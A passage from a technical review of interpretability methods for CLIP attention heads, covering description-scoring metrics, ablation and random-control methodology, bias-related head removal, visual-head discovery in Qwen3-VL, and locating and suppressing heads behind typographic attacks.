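Only 5 of the 18 metrics passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, F1 (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Most failures came from concepts that were rare in the data, as in the fence example. Cosine similarity passed, but adding a constant to every activation changes it a lot. On units with a known correct description, such as output neurons, correlation was best at ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Hidden units may differ, and passing both tests does not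 prove a metric is good.

The last row of the table matters for language-model scoring, which often saves money by using only some of the most active inputs and some random ones. When the sample is half of each, correlation behaves more like recall and often misses descriptions that are too broad.

CoSy is biased towards narrow descriptions. Generated pictures of poodles would activate the dog unit as reliably as pictures of dogs in general, and the control photographs would count as negatives even if some showed dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining two tests, one in which people look at the unit's top images to estimate recall and one that uses generated images to estimate precision. "Poodle" would do badly on recall, "animal" would do badly on precision, and "dog" would do well on both.

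They found no study with human raters that used a metric passing both tests, mainly because recall requires labels for only the most active images, while correlation also requires labels for images on which the unit is inactive. One can reduce the number of labels needed for correlation by labelling a larger share of the active images than of the inactive ones, then correcting for the imbalance when calculating the score.

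### Whether larger models are easier to interpret

Both papers on coherence scores conclude that larger CLIP models are generally easier to interpret, but the human study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that larger scale did not improve interpretability. It tested nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, trained on one million to 400 million images. For every network, people who were shown example photographs picked the more activating of two new photographs about 80% of the time.

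These results do not directly contradict each other. A person can predict a unit's response without being able to name what it responds to, and a head can have five coherent texts that don't help anyone predict its output. The human study also tested neurons and channels, not attention heads. Its only CLIP models were a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B, so it did not compare a small CLIP transformer with a large one.

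The choice of layers may explain part of the disagreement. Zimmermann and colleagues found that units in later layers were clearly easier to interpret in both CLIP models, but not in most of the other networks. They suggest that training on large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret and earlier ones harder. The coherence scores cover only the last four layers, which are the last third of a ViT-B but the last sixth of a ViT-L. The larger models might therefore score higher only because their scored heads are later in the network relative to its depth. Comparing the last four layers of a ViT-B with the last eight of a ViT-L would be fairer.

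The coherence scores only partly support an effect of model size. Among OpenAI's models, the association score rises only from 0.437 for ViT-B-32 to 0.453 for ViT-L-14. When the language models judge the texts, OpenAI's ViT-L-14 has the smallest share of heads with at least three fitting texts but the largest share with five, so the cutoff determines which OpenAI model looks most interpretable. The larger model has a clearer advantage among those trained on LAION-2B, but that comparison includes only one model of each size, and the models also differ in patch size.

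The 80% figure also comes from an easy version of the task, in which the two photographs were among the most and least activating in the dataset. When the researchers chose slightly less extreme photographs for a ResNet-50 and the CLIP ResNet-50, people did much worse. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes were not always easy to predict with these photographs. People seem to have learned mainly about the strongest responses from the examples they saw, much as a description with high recall can be wrong about most other images.

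Comparing more models this way is expensive. Testing every unit of GoogLeNet alone would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduces an automatic measure that correlates well with the human results. Researchers could use it to compare small and large CLIP encoders at matching depths, and have human raters check a sample of the units.

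## Testing a role by removing the component

A description can predict a head's output perfectly even if CLIP's answers never depend on that head. Testing whether they do requires changing the head's output and checking whether the answers change. The result depends on what replaces the output, whether later layers can respond, and which other removals one compares it with.

### Zero, average or another image's output

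Researchers replace a head's output with zero, with its average over a dataset (mean-ablation), or with the same head's output on another, randomly chosen image (resampling).

Suppose a head adds 3 to the "waterbird" score when the background is water and 1 when it is land. The rest of the model adds a fixed amount for each picture, and CLIP answers "waterbird" if the total is above zero.

| Picture | Rest of the model | Intact | Zero | Average | Resampled |
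|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on water | −2.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 or −1.5 |
| Waterbird on land | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 or 0.5 |

The intact model classifies both birds as waterbirds, which is wrong for the first. Zeroing the head corrects that mistake but makes the model misclassify the second bird, because zeroing also removes the 2 units that the head adds on average. Mean-ablation keeps those 2 units and removes only the part that depends on the background, so the model classifies both birds correctly. With resampling, the answer depends on which image the new output came from, so one has to average over many images.

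A claim about a component's role is usually about the part of its output that varies between images, so mean-ablation is the natural choice. The difference may be small in practice, and *Debiasing CLIP* reports none between the two in its experiments. But a head's average output can be a vector that the head never writes. If a head writes either "indoors" or "outdoors", the average is something in between, and later layers might respond to it in unusual ways. Resampling avoids this because every replacement is a real output, although it may not fit the rest of the picture.

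### Letting later layers respond

Replacing a head's direct contribution in the finished image vector leaves all other contributions unchanged. Changing the head's output while the model runs also changes the input to later layers, so their contributions can increase or decrease.

Suppose a head adds 4 units of "red" to the image vector and later heads add 1 more. Removing only the head's direct contribution leaves 1 unit. If the later heads get their information about red from this head, removing the head during the run leaves 0. If they instead add 3 units once the head is removed, the total falls only from 5 to 3.

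This compensation is called self-repair, and it makes a component look less important than it is in the intact model. Researchers have studied it mostly in language models. In CLIP, the signs of self-repair came from averaging a whole layer of neurons in ViT-B-32, so we can't infer from them how much CLIP compensates for one missing head.

One could measure this compensation by removing a head during the run, splitting the new image vector into contributions, and comparing each later component's contribution with its value in the intact model. Later heads that now add more along the missing direction are compensating. Heads in the same layer can't compensate for each other because they work in parallel. The two kinds of removal should give similar results for layer 23, the last layer of ViT-L/14, but both are worth reporting for layer 20.

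### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

If removing a head lowers CLIP's accuracy on colour questions, CLIP needed that head for some of its correct answers. Unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence, because a second head may carry the same information. Removing both heads at once would reveal this. Removing larger sets of heads catches more of this redundancy but doesn't show which heads in the set mattered.

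Testing sufficiency requires a different experiment. One could take a photograph of a red car and replace a head's output with its output on the same car in blue. If CLIP then matches the picture with "a blue car", changing that head's output was enough to change the colour in the answer. A head can be necessary but not sufficient if several heads have to change together.

If a head is specific to colour, removing it should affect colour questions more than other questions, and more than removing some other head does. A general drop in accuracy doesn't establish either difference.

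Removing a head can also improve accuracy. Lin and colleagues hypothesize that some heads harm CLIP's final representation. An improvement still shows that the answers depended on the head, but in a way that led to mistakes. The best-known test of head labels in CLIP checks for this kind of improvement.

### Waterbirds

The Waterbirds dataset pastes photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land. CLIP must classify the bird, and a mismatched background can cause errors. Gandelsman and colleagues read the TextSpan lists for each model's heads and labelled some heads "geolocation" or "image-location". They replaced these heads' direct contributions with their averages and measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. As a control, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials and reported the best of the five results.

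| Heads removed | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads, best of five draws | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

In ViT-L-14, removing the location heads raised worst-group accuracy by 25.2 points, but one random removal raised it by 10.0. In ViT-B-16, the best random removal produced more than half of the gain from removing the location heads.

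Removing random heads can raise accuracy on the worst group. In ViT-L-14, that group is landbirds on water, which CLIP often misclassifies as waterbirds. Any change that makes CLIP predict "landbird" slightly more often will improve accuracy on this group, whatever information the removed heads carried. The results for all four groups are therefore more informative than the worst group's result alone.

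| Bird and background | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Landbird on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Landbird on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |

If the removed heads carried information about the background, accuracy should improve for both mismatched groups and stay the same or fall for the matched groups. The mismatched groups improved in all three models. A general shift towards "landbird" can't explain this, because it would have lowered accuracy for waterbirds on land. The matched groups mostly got slightly worse, as expected. This pattern is better evidence for the location label than the 25-point gain, although the paper doesn't give the same breakdown for the random removals.

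#### What the control leaves open

The paper doesn't report how many location heads were removed, so we don't know whether removing ten random heads is a fair comparison. We can't work out the number from the published lists either. In layers 20 to 22 of ViT-L-14, six heads have top-five lists made up entirely of places and scenes, and about eight more have three or four such texts. The number removed would be much smaller if only the clear cases were labelled as location heads than if the mixed ones were included.

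The paper also doesn't say whether the random heads came from the same layers as the location heads. If the ten random heads were drawn from all 384 in ViT-L-14, on average fewer than two would be in the last four layers, and removing the direct contributions of the others would change almost nothing. The control would then mostly compare late heads with early heads.

Five draws are too few in any case. A simple way to compare a chosen set with random sets is the rank p-value

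p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

where R is the number of random sets and b is the number that score at least as high as the chosen set. If the chosen set were just another random draw, it would have a one in six chance of coming first among six sets. Five random draws therefore can't give a p-value below 1/6, or about 0.17, however large the gain is. One needs at least 19 draws to reach 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01.

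The location heads beat all five random sets in each of the three models, which would happen by chance one time in 216 if the three tests were independent. But that calculation assumes that the random sets differ from the location heads only in the information they carry, which is doubtful if they also differ in number and layer.

#### Repeating the experiment

Other researchers have repeated this removal and found smaller gains for ViT-L/14. Gentile and colleagues measured a gain of 20.1 points, and *Debiasing CLIP* reports 17.3, from 44.5% to 61.8%. Differences in how people labelled the heads or in the text prompts could explain the smaller gains. For ViT-H/14, the unedited score is 50.3% in *Debiasing CLIP* but 37.2% in the original paper. That difference is about twice the 6.1-point gain the original reports from removing the heads, so the numbers are hard to compare across papers.

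*Debiasing CLIP* also tests the removal on CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs that includes a hard subset with unusual backgrounds, such as a polar bear on grass. CLIP has to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Removing the location heads lowered accuracy on the hard subset from 54.8% to 52.6% in ViT-B/16, from 66.1% to 62.5% in ViT-L/14 and from 72.7% to 71.4% in ViT-H/14. If the heads carried only misleading background information, removing them should have raised accuracy here too. They may carry other information that helps CLIP tell 1,000 classes apart but not two kinds of bird. The label "location" could still be right, but it is probably incomplete.

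### Finding heads from CLIP's mistakes

*Debiasing CLIP* finds the heads from the images that CLIP gets wrong, without reading text lists. Its method, Locate-Then-Correct, first selects images whose background doesn't match the bird. For each image, it finds the head that contributes most to CLIP choosing its answer over the alternative. It then compares how often each head contributes most when the answer is wrong and when it is right.

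Suppose head A comes first on 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, while head B comes first on 10% of the wrong answers and 50% of the right ones. Head A probably contributes information about the background, and head B information about the bird. The method counts a head as background-related or bird-related only if the difference exceeds a threshold. Finding these heads requires validation images labeled with both bird and background, although a variant uses CLIP's predictions in place of the background labels.

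The correction has two steps. The first replaces the output of the background-related heads with its average. The second, called knowledge injection, strengthens the bird-related heads. GPT-4o lists visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds, and each difference gives a direction u between two text vectors. The method then changes the head's output z to

z + (⟨z, u⟩ / ⟨u, u⟩)·u

which doubles the part of z that lies along u. The table shows how much each step contributes to worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

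| Change | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Background heads averaged | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| Bird heads strengthened | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| Both | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from strengthening the bird heads, especially in ViT-L/14. Averaging alone raises that model's accuracy by 7.3 points, less than removing the heads chosen with TextSpan does. But 7.3 points is a large effect for a single head, and the method selected only one background-related head in that model.

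The random control doesn't help interpret the 7.3 points, because the random heads also received the second step. Strengthening an arbitrary head could easily do harm, for example by amplifying a background signal. The drop to 15.2% shows that it matters where one strengthens the output, but a fair control would average one random head and do nothing else.

The experiments on gender measured the difference in accuracy between men and women in the ten occupations with the largest gap. In ViT-B/16, averaging the gender-related heads lowered the gap from 74.0 to 43.9 points. Applying both steps to random heads lowered it more, to 30.5. A smaller gap can mean that the model treats men and women more equally, or that it has become bad at recognising the occupation for both, so one should also report accuracy for each group.

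In another test, the researchers changed the task from naming the bird to naming the background, and their method selected a different head. Removing the new selection reduced accuracy on backgrounds much more than removing the original background heads. They conclude that the original heads associate the background with a kind of bird rather than simply representing it. Such a head would respond to water but write something closer to "waterbird" than to "lake", which a label based on selectivity alone would miss. They found no such separation for gender, where both searches led to the same heads.

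### Gender heads against matched controls

Yasser and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on a ViT-L-14. They removed the direct contributions of the four heads they had linked to gender, two in layer 21 and one each in layers 22 and 23. For comparison, they drew ten random sets of four heads with the same number in each layer. CLIP had to choose one of 42 occupations for each of 25,416 photographs of people.

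They measured bias with Cramér's V, which for two gender groups is

V = √(χ² / N), where χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

O is the number of people of one gender who receive a given prediction, E is the number expected if gender made no difference, and N is the total number of people. V is 0 if men and women receive the same predictions in the same proportions, and rises to 1 if men and women never receive the same prediction.

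| Heads removed | Accuracy | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.30% | 0.381 |
| Four gender heads | 64.72% | 0.362 |
| Four random heads, average of ten sets | 64.16% | 0.381 |

The standard deviation of V across the random sets was only 0.002, so the reduction of 0.019 is far outside their range. The rank p-value is still 1/11, or about 0.09, because there were only ten sets. Drawing more random sets would probably give a much lower p-value.

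A bigger problem is how Yasser and colleagues chose the heads. They tried 2,400 combinations of two thresholds, kept the one that reduced V most without lowering accuracy, and reported the final result on the same images. They acknowledge the circularity and argue that the random control makes up for it, but the ten random sets weren't chosen by a search, so the comparison still favors the selected heads. They could shuffle the heads' scores within each layer, repeat the whole search on the shuffled scores, and compare the best results. Choosing the thresholds on half of the images and testing on the other half would also help.

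The changes in individual predictions are harder to explain by selection. With no heads removed, CLIP labeled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses and 13.4% as doctors. Removing L23H4 alone changed these figures to 60.9% and 26.3%, while the figures for male doctors moved by less than two percentage points. For women working as craftsmen, removing the same head reduced the wrong answer "seller" from 38.6% to 32.3% and raised the right answer from 31.6% to 39.2%. A gender signal in L23H4 would explain both results, whereas removing information only about nursing should have little effect on other occupations.

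Removing all four heads also caused new errors. Accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points, and accuracy on male craftsmen fell from 41.5% to 38.6%. Of the 19 occupations with a significant gender difference, 11 improved, 7 got worse and 1 stayed the same. Yasser and colleagues therefore present the removal as a way to diagnose bias rather than correct it.

Removing the three candidate heads for age had almost no effect, lowering V only from 0.224 to 0.222. For security guards, where CLIP does much better on young people than on older ones, removing all three slightly increased V. Only 29 of the guards are older, so one changed answer moves their accuracy by 3.4 points. Age may be spread across many heads, or the method may have chosen the wrong ones, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

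### Twelve ways to find a visual head

The most thorough use of random controls is in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Md Abdul Kadir and Daniel Sonntag, October 2026), which studies a different kind of model. Qwen3-VL-8B gives text answers to questions about images. Its image encoder turns the picture into tokens, and a language model reads these together with the question. The heads studied attend from the prompt or the answer to the image tokens, so they are in the language model, not the image encoder.

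Researchers often look for "visual heads" by measuring how much attention each head pays to the part of the image that a question is about. This requires several choices, and Kadir and Sonntag tried every combination of three:

- The question either gives a position ("What is happening in the third panel?") or names an object ("Find the truck.").
- The attention comes from the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question, or the tokens of the generated answer. They call this the attention source.
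- The images are comic panels or ordinary photographs.

For each of the 12 combinations, they took the 100 highest-scoring heads, about 9% of the total. When they split the same data into random halves, the lists from the two halves shared 96 to 99 heads. A median of 84 of the 100 heads stayed on the list when the images changed, 55 when the type of question changed, and 49 when the attention source changed. Two papers could therefore report rather different "visual heads" in the same model because they measured attention from different tokens.

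#### Steering and masking

They tested each set of heads in two ways. First, they steered the heads by making them attend to one cell of a grid of four pictures. The steering score is the model's probability for the correct answer when the heads attend to the correct cell, minus that probability when they attend to a wrong cell. Second, they masked the heads by stopping them from attending to the image at all. The necessity score is the resulting drop in the probability of the correct answer, minus the drop on images that contain none of the answer options.

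The table gives the results for four of the combinations, all found with ordinary photographs.

| Question | Attention source | Necessity | Steering | Steering, random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Last token | −0.002 | 0.159 | 0.092 |
| Position | Question tokens | 0.036 | 0.169 | −0.056 |
| Object | Last token | −0.002 | −0.132 | 0.257 |
| Object | Question tokens | 0.126 | 0.148 | 0.147 |

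The last column is the average for 20 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the discovered set. None of the 12 discovered sets steered the answer significantly better than its random sets (rank p-values from 0.14 to 1). Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparing heads with a single random set, as earlier papers did, could have made almost any result look good or bad.

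Masking gave much clearer results. For random sets, the average necessity score was always close to zero. The two sets found with object questions and attention from the question tokens scored 0.116 (comics) and 0.126 (photographs), and both scored higher than all 250 layer-matched random sets. Their scores were 17 to 19 standard deviations above the random average. The rank p-value for each is 1/251, or about 0.004. The Holm correction for testing 12 sets multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, which gives 0.048.

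Only these two sets passed after correction, but the other ten had just 20 random draws each. With 20 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, which becomes about 0.57 after multiplying by 12, so none of the ten could have passed. Removing several of them had a larger effect than removing any of their random sets, so the results don't show that the model doesn't need them.

#### Ruling out general damage

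Masking 100 heads could lower accuracy simply because it disrupts the model. To test this, Kadir and Sonntag tried other masks that should also be disruptive, including all the heads in three neighbouring layers and random sets of 200 and 400 heads. None had a necessity score above 0.025. The 100 heads that attend most to images in general scored −0.002, so attending heavily to the image doesn't make a head necessary.

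They built a second test that compares hiding the cell with the answer to hiding another cell of the same size. General damage should be equal in both cases and cancel out. Greying out the cell itself gave the maximum score of 0.716. The two strongest sets scored 0.381 and 0.333, and the four sets based on the last token scored at most 0.007.

The size of the set made a large difference. For the two strongest sets, the top 20 to 60 heads scored 0.015 to 0.045, while the top 100 to 160 scored 0.09 to 0.20. When the researchers masked groups of 9 to 29 heads drawn from those shared by two discovery settings, they found no effect. Someone who removed these heads a few at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

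The effect of object questions and question tokens also appeared in two smaller Qwen models. Kadir and Sonntag tested steering in detail at only one strength, which was very high. A pilot experiment suggests that some discovered sets do better than random ones at a lower strength, so it would be too strong to conclude that these heads can't steer the model.

### What carries over to image encoders

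The finding about attention sources has no direct counterpart in CLIP's image encoder, which receives no question. Only the class token's final state becomes the image vector, so one would normally measure attention from that token. But researchers who study encoders make other choices that could change the selected heads just as much, such as the description pool, the image collection and the number of texts that a person reads before labelling a head. They could measure the effect of each choice in the same way, by changing it alone and checking how much the selected heads overlap before and after, compared with the overlap between heads selected from two random halves of the same data.

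The lesson about random draws also applies here, although the number needed depends on the experiment. Random sets barely differed in Yasser and colleagues' measure of gender bias, but one of five random removals raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 10 points. Researchers can't know the spread in advance, so they have to estimate it from the draws. Matching by layer is at least as important in CLIP as in Qwen3-VL, because direct contributions are concentrated in the last few layers. The random control in *Pruning the Paradox* may not have been matched by layer.

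Tests of single heads have few possible controls, a problem the Qwen3-VL study didn't face. A layer of ViT-L/14 has 16 heads, so a claim about one head has only 15 possible controls in the same layer, and the rank p-value can't go below 1/16. Researchers can report the result for all 15, repeat the test on similar heads in other CLIP models, or test a set of heads instead. A set with two heads in layer 21 and one each in layers 22 and 23 has 20,475 possible control sets that have the same number of heads in each layer and share none with it.

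### A specification for a sound test

Four heads in the OpenCLIP ViT-L-14 have TextSpan lists that are mostly about colour: L21H0, L21H9, L22H10 and L22H11. Suppose someone claims that CLIP uses them to recognise colours. A good test would go as follows:

1. Write down the heads, the kind of removal and the expected result before measuring anything. For instance, averaging the four heads' direct contributions should lower accuracy on colours by at least ten points more than accuracy on shapes. Any adjustment of labels or thresholds should use separate images.
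2. Choose a task that needs the property. Here, CLIP could choose between "a red car", "a blue car" and other colours for a collection of car photographs.
3. Choose a task that doesn't need the property, preferably with the same photographs. CLIP could choose between "a convertible", "a van" and "a pickup truck". Using the same pictures ensures that only the question differs.
4. Calculate the drop in accuracy on each task and subtract the second drop from the first.
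5. Do the same for at least 250 random sets, each with two heads from layer 21 and two from layer 22, leaving out the four colour heads. There are 8,281 such sets to draw from.
6. Repeat the test with the removal inside the running model, and with larger and smaller sets of heads.

Suppose removing the colour heads lowers accuracy by 14 points on colours and 2 points on body types, a difference of 12. If removing 4 of the 250 random sets produces a difference of 12 or more, the p-value is 5/251, or about 0.02. If removing the colour heads had instead lowered accuracy by 14 points on colours and 13 on body types, the difference of 1 would show that the removal damaged recognition in general.

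The random sets also correct for unequal difficulty. If colours are harder for CLIP than body types, removing almost any set of heads will reduce accuracy more on colours. Removing the random sets will then produce large differences too, and removing the colour heads will have to produce a larger one.

A positive result would show that CLIP uses these heads for colour in car photographs. Testing fruit or clothing would show whether the result extends beyond cars. If the removal has no effect, the next step would be to check whether later layers compensate and whether other heads also carry colour. L22H14, whose list includes "A silver color" and "Image with a white color", would be a good candidate to remove along with them. Even if CLIP can answer without these heads, the label could still correctly describe what they write.

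## A worked case: heads that read written text

CLIP may classify a picture of a cat as a goose if someone adds the word "Goose" to it. Researchers call this a typographic attack. The example comes from *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, by Bohan Liu and colleagues at the University of Virginia. Goh and colleagues at OpenAI had described this kind of error in their 2021 article on CLIP's multimodal neurons and linked it to the way those neurons respond both to a thing and to symbols for it.

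In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) pasted wrong class names at random places onto photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. This lowered accuracy from 74.4% to 46.9% for a ViT-B and from 85.1% to 61.9% for the much larger ViT-bigG. In a CLIP model for skin lesions, pasted text lowered accuracy on a melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%.

They then looked for the layers where the word enters the class token. At each layer they trained two linear probes, simple classifiers that take the class token as input, one to predict the object and the other to predict the pasted word. Accuracy on the object rose gradually through the network. Accuracy on the word stayed low at first, rose sharply in the second half and ended above 99% in every model. Attention blocks raised word accuracy and MLP blocks tended to lower it, so attention heads probably add the word to the class token. However,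 a probe can detect information that CLIP never uses, and it doesn't show which heads supplied that information.

### A list of letters

One candidate is L22H8 in the OpenCLIP ViT-L-14, whose top five TextSpan sentences each name a letter, such as V or F. This is evidence about the head's content, but distinguishing a V from an F would not by itself make the model classify a cat as a goose. To cause that error, the head has to write something close to "goose", or pass the letters to a later component that does.

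The decomposition can be used to check this directly, by running the cat picture with and without the word and seeing whether the head's contribution moves towards the text vector for "goose". None of the three papers reports this check for any individual head.

The list is also a poor guide to how many heads read text. L23H11 has two sentences about the letters N and J, followed by "Serendipitous discovery", "A fin" and "Unusual angle". It might read text among other things, or the first two sentences might appear because the pool contains so many about letters.

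### Attention to written regions

Hufe and colleagues start from where a head looks. For each picture, their typographic attention score is

(attention on patches with text) / (attention on all patches)

and they add this up over 10,000 photographs. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the class token, 0.3 to patches with text and 0.1 to other patches. Its score for that picture is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. The score ignores the 0.6, so a head that takes very little from the image can still score highly.

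For this measurement they pasted the text onto the bottom two rows of patches. In a 16 by 16 grid, evenly spread attention would score 0.125. A head that always attended to the bottom of the picture would score near 1 even if it didn't respond to text.

There is evidence against that explanation for L6H5, the highest-scoring head in the ViT-B. When the text appeared at random positions, the head shifted its attention from the class token to the patches. It did the same on some unaltered ImageNet images, which turned out to contain watermarks or copyright notices. The share of its attention on patches separated altered from unaltered images with an AUC of 0.887, which would probably have been higher without the incidental text in the unaltered set.

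The search for a set of heads goes down the ranking and sets each head's output at the class token to zero. It keeps a head in the set if this raises accuracy on pictures with pasted text. It ends when accuracy on ordinary pictures has dropped by a point, or after ten rejected heads in a row. The search selected 8 of the 144 heads in the ViT-B and 29 in the ViT-L. The paper reports the 29 as 10.1% of 288 heads, but 24 layers of 16 heads make 384, so the share is 7.6%.

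Removing these sets of heads raised accuracy on the pasted-text pictures by 17 to 22 points in five models and changed ordinary ImageNet-100 accuracy by less than one point. The search kept only heads whose removal helped on such pictures, so part of the gain comes from how the heads were selected. The results on photographs of real objects with handwritten sticky notes are more convincing. On Disentangling, one such dataset, accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points.

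Comparing head removal with blurring suggests how much of the pasted word's influence goes through the selected heads. Hufe and colleagues located the pasted words with a text detector and blurred them. In the ViT-B, blurring raised accuracy by 21.6 points and removing the eight heads raised it by 19.9, or 92% as much. In the ViT-G, the figures were 32.9 and 22.1 points, or 67%. So in the larger model, a good part of the word's influence probably reaches the output by other routes. The paper doesn't report removing random heads, so we can't tell how much removing any eight heads would have raised accuracy.

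### A sparse dictionary for each head

Liu and colleagues object that *Dyslexify* doesn't check what the heads pass on, and try to examine this directly. They use a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a later value instead of rebuilding its input. Theirs takes the outputs of all the heads in a layer and predicts what the attention block adds to the residual stream.

An ordinary dictionary could learn a feature that is active when one head finds fur or when another finds letters. To prevent this, each head has its own encoder. Leaving out constants,

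z = TopK(W₁x₁, W₂x₂, ..., W_h x_h)
output ≈ D·z

where xᵢ is the output of head i, Wᵢ is that head's encoder, TopK keeps the 128 largest activations in the layer, and D is a decoder that all the heads share. A head with 64 output numbers gets 1,024 features, and every feature reads from exactly one head. Liu and colleagues trained these transcoders on ImageNet pictures, without labels, for the last 20% of the layers in five OpenCLIP models.

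#### The text attribution score

The next step is to find the features that written text drives. Let w be a feature's encoder vector, vⱼ what the head reads from token j (its value vector), and aⱼ the attention weight on that token. The feature receives

b = Σ aⱼ·gⱼ, where gⱼ = ⟨vⱼ, w⟩

If the head attended slightly more to token j, the other weights would shrink to make room. The resulting change in b is proportional to

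aⱼ·(gⱼ − b)

which is positive only if the token drives the feature more than the head's average token does.

| Token | Attention a | Drive g | a·(g − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written word | 0.4 | 4 | 0.92 |
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.75 |
| Class token | 0.1 | 0 | −0.17 |

Here b is 1.7. The cat gets the most attention, so an attention map would highlight it, but only the word supports the feature.

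The score keeps the positive values and averages them separately over the patches with text and the patches without. The normalised score is the first average divided by the sum of the two, so 1 means that only text supports the feature. A head's score is the average over its features. To know where the text is, Liu and colleagues shrink each picture along one dimension and print a word in the empty strip this leaves at the top, bottom, left or right. They vary the side so that a head that always attends to the bottom doesn't score highly.

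### Exemplars that share only their writing

The exemplars for features with high text attribution show unrelated objects, and the attribution falls on the letters. One set contains product labels, book covers, stock-photo watermarks and engraved plaques. Another contains pictures with the similar-looking words "Tamron" and "Tabor".

The table shows four features that the paper uses as illustrations. Clarity is the average similarity of a feature's exemplars in CLIP's joint space.

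| Model and head | Kind of exemplar | Text attribution | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, L10H7 | Unrelated pictures with text | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| ViT-B/16, L10H4 | Similar objects | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| ViT-L/14, L23H13 | Unrelated pictures with text | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| ViT-L/14, L22H6 | Similar objects | 0.09 | 0.86 |

Liu and colleagues picked these features from the extremes, so the contrast is sharper than it would be for typical ones. But keeping only features with a clarity above 0.5 would discard both features that read text. A coherence score on text descriptions could instead be high for the same role, since all five sentences describing L22H8 are about letters.

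Liu and colleagues use low clarity to find the heads that read text. They select every head whose average clarity is more than one standard deviation below the mean for its layer. This needs no labels and no pictures with added text. A head with no role at all would also have low clarity, so the method could select it by mistake. In the last layers, however, heads with low clarity tended to have high text attribution. The correlation was negative in all 29 of the late layers they examined, but each layer had at most 16 heads, so the estimate for any single layer was imprecise.

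The choice of pictures can make the method fail. When every picture carried one of the same five words, features that respond to written text collected exemplars showing the same word. CLIP gives such pictures similar vectors, so the clarity of these features rose. To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues suppressed each late head separately, recorded how much accuracy under attack recovered, and compared this with the clarity ranking. The rank correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in the ViT-B/16 and from 0.28 to zero in the ViT-H/14. Measuring the similarity of the same exemplars with DINOv2, which was not trained on text, kept the correlations at 0.59 and 0.28.

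### Moving attention from the patches to the class token

To test whether CLIP uses the selected heads, Liu and colleagues borrowed an intervention from *Dyslexify*. They set each head's attention on the class token to α and scaled down its attention on the patches so that it summed to 1 − α. When α is 1, the head takes nothing from the patches. Both teams varied α in steps and found that typographic attacks became less effective as α rose, which is better evidence than a single on-off comparison.

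The next table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five models from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. PAINT and Disentangling each have fewer than 200 photographs of objects with sticky notes. RTA-100 has 1,000 mixed examples. Text-D has 5,000 ImageNet pictures to which an image editor added things like neon signs, billboards and watermarks.

| Heads chosen by | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Text-D |
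|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| *Dyslexify* | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Low clarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 46.9%" is in percentage points. It comes from the ViT-H/14 on Disentangling, a small dataset, where accuracy rose from 39.4% to 86.2%. This is the largest of twenty results for the clarity selection. On Text-D, the same selection raised accuracy by 12.8 to 23.3 points.

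The loss of about 1% on ordinary pictures is an average as well. With the clarity selection, the ViT-bigG/14 lost 3.3 points. A gated version reduced this loss to 0.4 points by suppressing a head only when its output was longer than usual for a picture without text. The gate also kept most of the protection, which suggests that these heads produce longer outputs when text is present.

*Dyslexify* does worse on average in this comparison, but on the ViT-L/14 it beats both of the new selections on RTA-100, PAINT and Text-D. The *Dyslexify* numbers come from a rerun by Liu and colleagues and are somewhat lower than those in the original paper. The two methods also search different layers and stop under different rules, so a better defence doesn't necessarily come from a better account of what the heads do.

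### Random heads and an undivided dictionary

For each model, Liu and colleagues also suppressed 20 random sets of late heads, each the same size as the clarity selection. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, on pictures with added text.

| Model | Selected heads | Random sets, average | Random sets, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 | +11.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 | +11.7 |
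| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 | +16.5 |
| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 | +16.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 | +12.6 |

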